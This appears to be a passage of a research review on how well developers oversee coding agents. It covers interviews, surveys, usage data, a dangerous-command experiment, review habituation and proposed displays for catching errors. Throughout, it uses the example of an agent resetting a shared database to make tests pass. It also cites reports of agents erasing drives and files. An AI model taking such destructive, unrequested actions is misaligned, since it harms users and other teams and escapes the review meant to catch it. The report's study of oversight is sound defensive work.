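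Real-time monitoring was rare. Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who opened its logs skimmed them. The developers noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the developers saw little need to watch because they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

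Two of the 17 people interviewed said that correcting an agent mid-task was inefficient and unreliable. One found that even with the right context, the agent "doesn't get back on track", so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting also gets rid of any plan based on the mistake. But these are two people's experiences, from interviews in July and August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Like the researchers, 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft.

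Developers paid the most attention to reviewing the result, but they took shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. They also skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. A developer who reads the plan is more likely to catch the database reset, if the plan mentions it, than one who relies on passing tests, who would miss it.

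Some developers were much more careful. One read and approved every line because colleagues depended on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another constantly maintained the project's instruction file and called it "the most important asset". That developer was already regularly attending to part of the working context, although a file people write for the agent is easier to keep track of than notes the agent writes for itself.

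A more recent survey suggests that monitoring is now common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Agents now take on longer tasks, which may give people more reason to watch. But it is unclear from this answer how often or how closely they watch, and people may overstate their diligence. The researchers also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

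The developers mostly intervened when the agent strayed from the task. Their most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the request (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such a command may appear to serve the task, as when an agent resets a database to fix failing tests.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The types of action included running destructive commands, reading secrets and using outside services.

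Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Some developers may watch the agent instead of closely reviewing each action, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless action quickly.

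Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Of all respondents, 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so most would have no such record if the agent ran a database command.

### Approvals and interruptions in usage data

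Approval prompts are still a standard safeguard, but many people switch them off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products in April 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfectly attentive user would do the same if that share of the actions were acceptable, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they engage more with plans than with permission prompts, although rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes.

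Among users, 62% have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In those sessions, no routine prompt would appear before the agent reset the database.

People also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

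This looks like a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But some of the increase in interruptions probably occurs simply because users who have turned off approval prompts can't stop an action by refusing it and have to interrupt the agent instead. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data can't show whether they were watching during those turns.

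Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 250 words a minute would take nearly ten minutes per turn, or almost 40 minutes for a typical session of four turns. In sessions where the user showed the most expertise, the output was longer, at about 3,200 words per prompt.

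Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. These percentages are approximate because a classifier sorted the decisions. Resetting a database to fix some tests is a decision about how to do the work, the kind users mostly leave to the agent.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those it labels dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

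### A dangerous command among routine prompts

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The experiment changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no harm.

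The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the danger, so readers can calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

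The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. For dangers visible in the command itself, a person who checked every command after the classifier would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, no tester had outside knowledge, such as word from a colleague about who was using a database. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Developers would probably take more care with their own projects, but it isn't clear how much more.

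Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results show in real people the kind of decline that Turan's model of limited review capacity assumed.

The decline could have two causes. One is a loss of vigilance, which tends to happen when people watch for rare events over a long period, even if they are trying to concentrate. The other is habituation, a weaker response to a signal that keeps recurring, such as a prompt that has been harmless 50 times. Time and prompts accumulate together in a session, so this experiment can't separate the two causes.

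The distinction matters because a break may restore vigilance, while habituation calls for fewer prompts or prompts that don't all look the same. Wu and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people habituated less to computer warnings that changed in appearance. To find out which cause matters more for coding agents, researchers could give two groups the same amount of work but different numbers of prompts.

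The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest, and they might have done badly at the start too.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they were at their best. Limiting the number of prompts might prevent the later decline, but most testers would still have approved a dangerous command.

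Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was justifying a change to its own product. But the gap in the experiment is so large that ordinary bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

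### Reviewers approve more as they gain experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change in code review over about seven months in 2025. Their data cover 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they become part of a project. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

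The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups, from reviewers' earliest to their latest.

| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller increase, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over a longer period. About 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest did not change.

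Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. Reviewers whose approval rate rose tended to write fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.56. The researchers argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

The number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, though. Reviewers usually have to explain the changes they request, but they can approve code without comment if they find nothing wrong. If agents produced better code, reviewers could write fewer comments while reading it as carefully as before.

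There is good evidence that reviewers didn't simply become more lenient. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. However, the agents also received updates during 2025, which may explain some of the rise. The pull requests did not get smaller, but the study did not measure their quality.

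Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, which is hard because a reviewer gains experience only as time passes. They found that experience predicted approval better than time did. Experience could also improve the code. A reviewer who assigns tasks to an agent may learn which tasks suit it and how to describe them, and would then have good reason to approve more of the results.

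The typical time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew. This delay doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals, so these reviewers were not approving everything automatically.

The study therefore shows that people approve more of an agent's code as they gain experience, but not that they miss more mistakes. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of declining attention. A dangerous command was always present, so better work by the agent could not explain why testers who had already answered 50 prompts caught fewer of these commands.

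### Damage that nobody reviewed

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some describe real damage, such as erased drives and lost documents, while others describe security weaknesses that could lead to it. Failures in user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of the reports.

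In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, so there was no review. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a good decision. Six reports fall into both groups. Inattentive reading may have contributed in some cases, but the reports are mainly evidence of missing reviews and uninformative approval prompts.

Even a careful reader can miss a risk if the approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The prompt for a test script that resets a database could look just as ordinary. Codex once asked to run a long shell command to replace one word in a file, and offered to stop asking about all commands that begin with `sed -i`, which edits files directly.

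These reports can't show how often such failures occur, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without one. They also underrepresent unnoticed damage. Among reports that made the timing clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, but people who never notice harm seldom report it.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user can review the actual effects of all the commands together instead of guessing what each one will do. In tests, agents using the system noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. But the system protects only files, so it can't hold back a command sent to a shared database on another machine.

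### From code and commands to context

These studies concern finished code, proposed commands and the agent's output. None measured whether developers read the working context, so they are indirect evidence about how well people would review memory notes.

Context may get even less attention than permission prompts. A prompt stops the agent until someone answers, while most context displays show nothing until the user opens them. Most of the developers interviewed for the MemoSync study looked at their agent's memory only after something had gone wrong. Notes also stay the same from one turn to the next. A developer who has seen the database note 30 times without any trouble may have stopped paying attention to it, and its wording won't change when it becomes false.

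On the other hand, a note in plain English is easier to judge than a shell command. People often reject agents' plans, which suggests that they do object to short descriptions of what an agent intends to do. MemoSync's list of notes and their expected uses is more like a plan than a shell command, and people in its trial often reviewed the list but did not report a clearly higher workload.

People may also become worse supervisors over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking and skills that oversight requires, though some of its evidence comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The concern is greatest for code review, since people who no longer write code may find it harder to judge. Programming practice matters much less for knowing facts such as which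 other teams use a database, which a developer could learn in a meeting.

### The same facts, arranged differently

If prompts are uninformative, a better display might solve much of the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who decided whether to approve an agent's proposed actions. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half of the proposed actions violated the user's instructions.

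In one scenario, the user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the request to the earlier step.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time per decision |
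| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

The last interface combined the facts into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting steps. It did not label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the user's instructions.

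The log and the consequence display contained identical facts, so comparing them is the most useful part of the experiment. People approved 39 unsafe actions with the log and 29 with the consequence display. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence display probably helped, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

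Providing the facts at all made a larger difference. Compared with the short description, the log cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 32.5%. It also more than doubled the time per decision and raised the average workload rating from 27.3 to 44.3 out of 100. Arranging the facts around the consequence took about five seconds less than the log, with nearly the same workload.

With each arrangement, people approved seven of 30 actions whose violations depended on connections across several steps. The database example could involve a similar chain, from note to plan to script.

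The results would also look different in ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and people behave as they did with the consequence display. They would take about nine hours to review all 1,000, catch the dangerous request 76% of the time, and refuse about 142 of the 999 acceptable ones. In practice, they would probably become less suspicious and refuse fewer requests of both kinds. The participants reviewed emails, documents and purchases, so the experiment is little evidence of how programmers would judge commands.

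The display would need another change to help with the stale note, because it compares actions with restrictions the user has stated, and the developer never said to leave the database alone. A more useful prompt might read: "This command will delete 4,000 records. The agent is relying on a note that nobody has checked since March." The harness could find the number of records and the date of the last check without detecting that the note is wrong. A developer who had heard about the other team would then have a good chance of making the connection, if they read the prompt.

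### Vibe-GUIDE's map of the project

A permanent overview of a project could prepare developers before any prompt appears. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that maps a project's functions and the connections between them. It shows which part the agent is working on and what has changed. Developers can open a part for more detail or use it to request a change.

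The researchers tested the system with 16 developers. Half used the map alongside a chat with the agent, and the others had the same interface without the map. Everyone completed three programming tasks that built on one another, then answered questions about the project.

The two groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The map group did better on questions about how parts of the project fit together but worse on questions about where the code was. With only eight people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. A map of connections could still be useful, for example by showing that another service reads from the database, if the map includes that service.

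The developers spent more time looking at the map than using it to direct the agent. They made 43 of their 47 requests through the chat. In 19 cases, the system updated the map after a request and named the parts that had changed. Developers then inspected an affected part in nine of those cases. All eight developers admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

The tests passed in every task, so the developers had little reason to check further. The researchers did not plant any mistakes, so the study can't show whether the map would have helped people find one. The map group also reported slightly less trust in the agent, which might make people check more but doesn't by itself show that they did.

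### Planting errors to check attention

The surest way to test whether people are paying attention is to give them an error with a known correction. Anthropic did this once per tester, but a harness could do it occasionally during normal work. For example, it could add a false note to the list a developer reviews before a turn and record whether they remove it.

The false note must never reach the model. If the developer overlooks it, the agent could act on it or copy it into a summary, where it would be hard to remove. The harness should show the note only on the developer's screen and reveal that it was a test immediately after the review. Developers should know in advance that such tests happen, or they may stop trusting the display.

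A note planted to test attention has to contradict something the developer certainly knows. If they have worked on the project's PostgreSQL database for a year and accept a note that the project uses MySQL, they probably weren't reading. A false claim about another team would be a poor test, because an attentive developer might not know that it was false.

A developer who catches most planted errors may still miss many real ones. If they catch 75% of planted errors but know enough to recognise only half of the real ones, they will catch about 38% of the real errors, assuming attention and knowledge are independent. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot, which might happen if they are cruder than real mistakes or always appear in the same style.

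Measuring one person's attention takes a long time. With one planted note a week, a developer would see about 12 in three months. If they caught nine, their catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 95%. A team of 20 would see 240 notes in that time, enough to estimate the team's average to within about six percentage points if the results are roughly independent. The results are therefore better suited to comparing displays or checking for a decline across a team than to judging individuals.

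Planted errors may also make developers more attentive, since someone who expects a false note every week has a reason to keep reading. This would help as long as the tests continue, but it would also make the measured catch rate higher than it would be without the tests. None of the studies here tested the effect of regular planting, so to measure it, a team would have to compare groups that receive planted notes at different rates.

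Planted errors could also be used to measure the catch rate needed in the rule for asking about a note. With the same two-minute checks and 240-minute savings, a developer who catches 17% of wrong notes should check any note with more than about a 4.9% chance of being wrong. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the threshold rises to about 16.7%. Both catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, and only a test with notes can show whether they apply to context.
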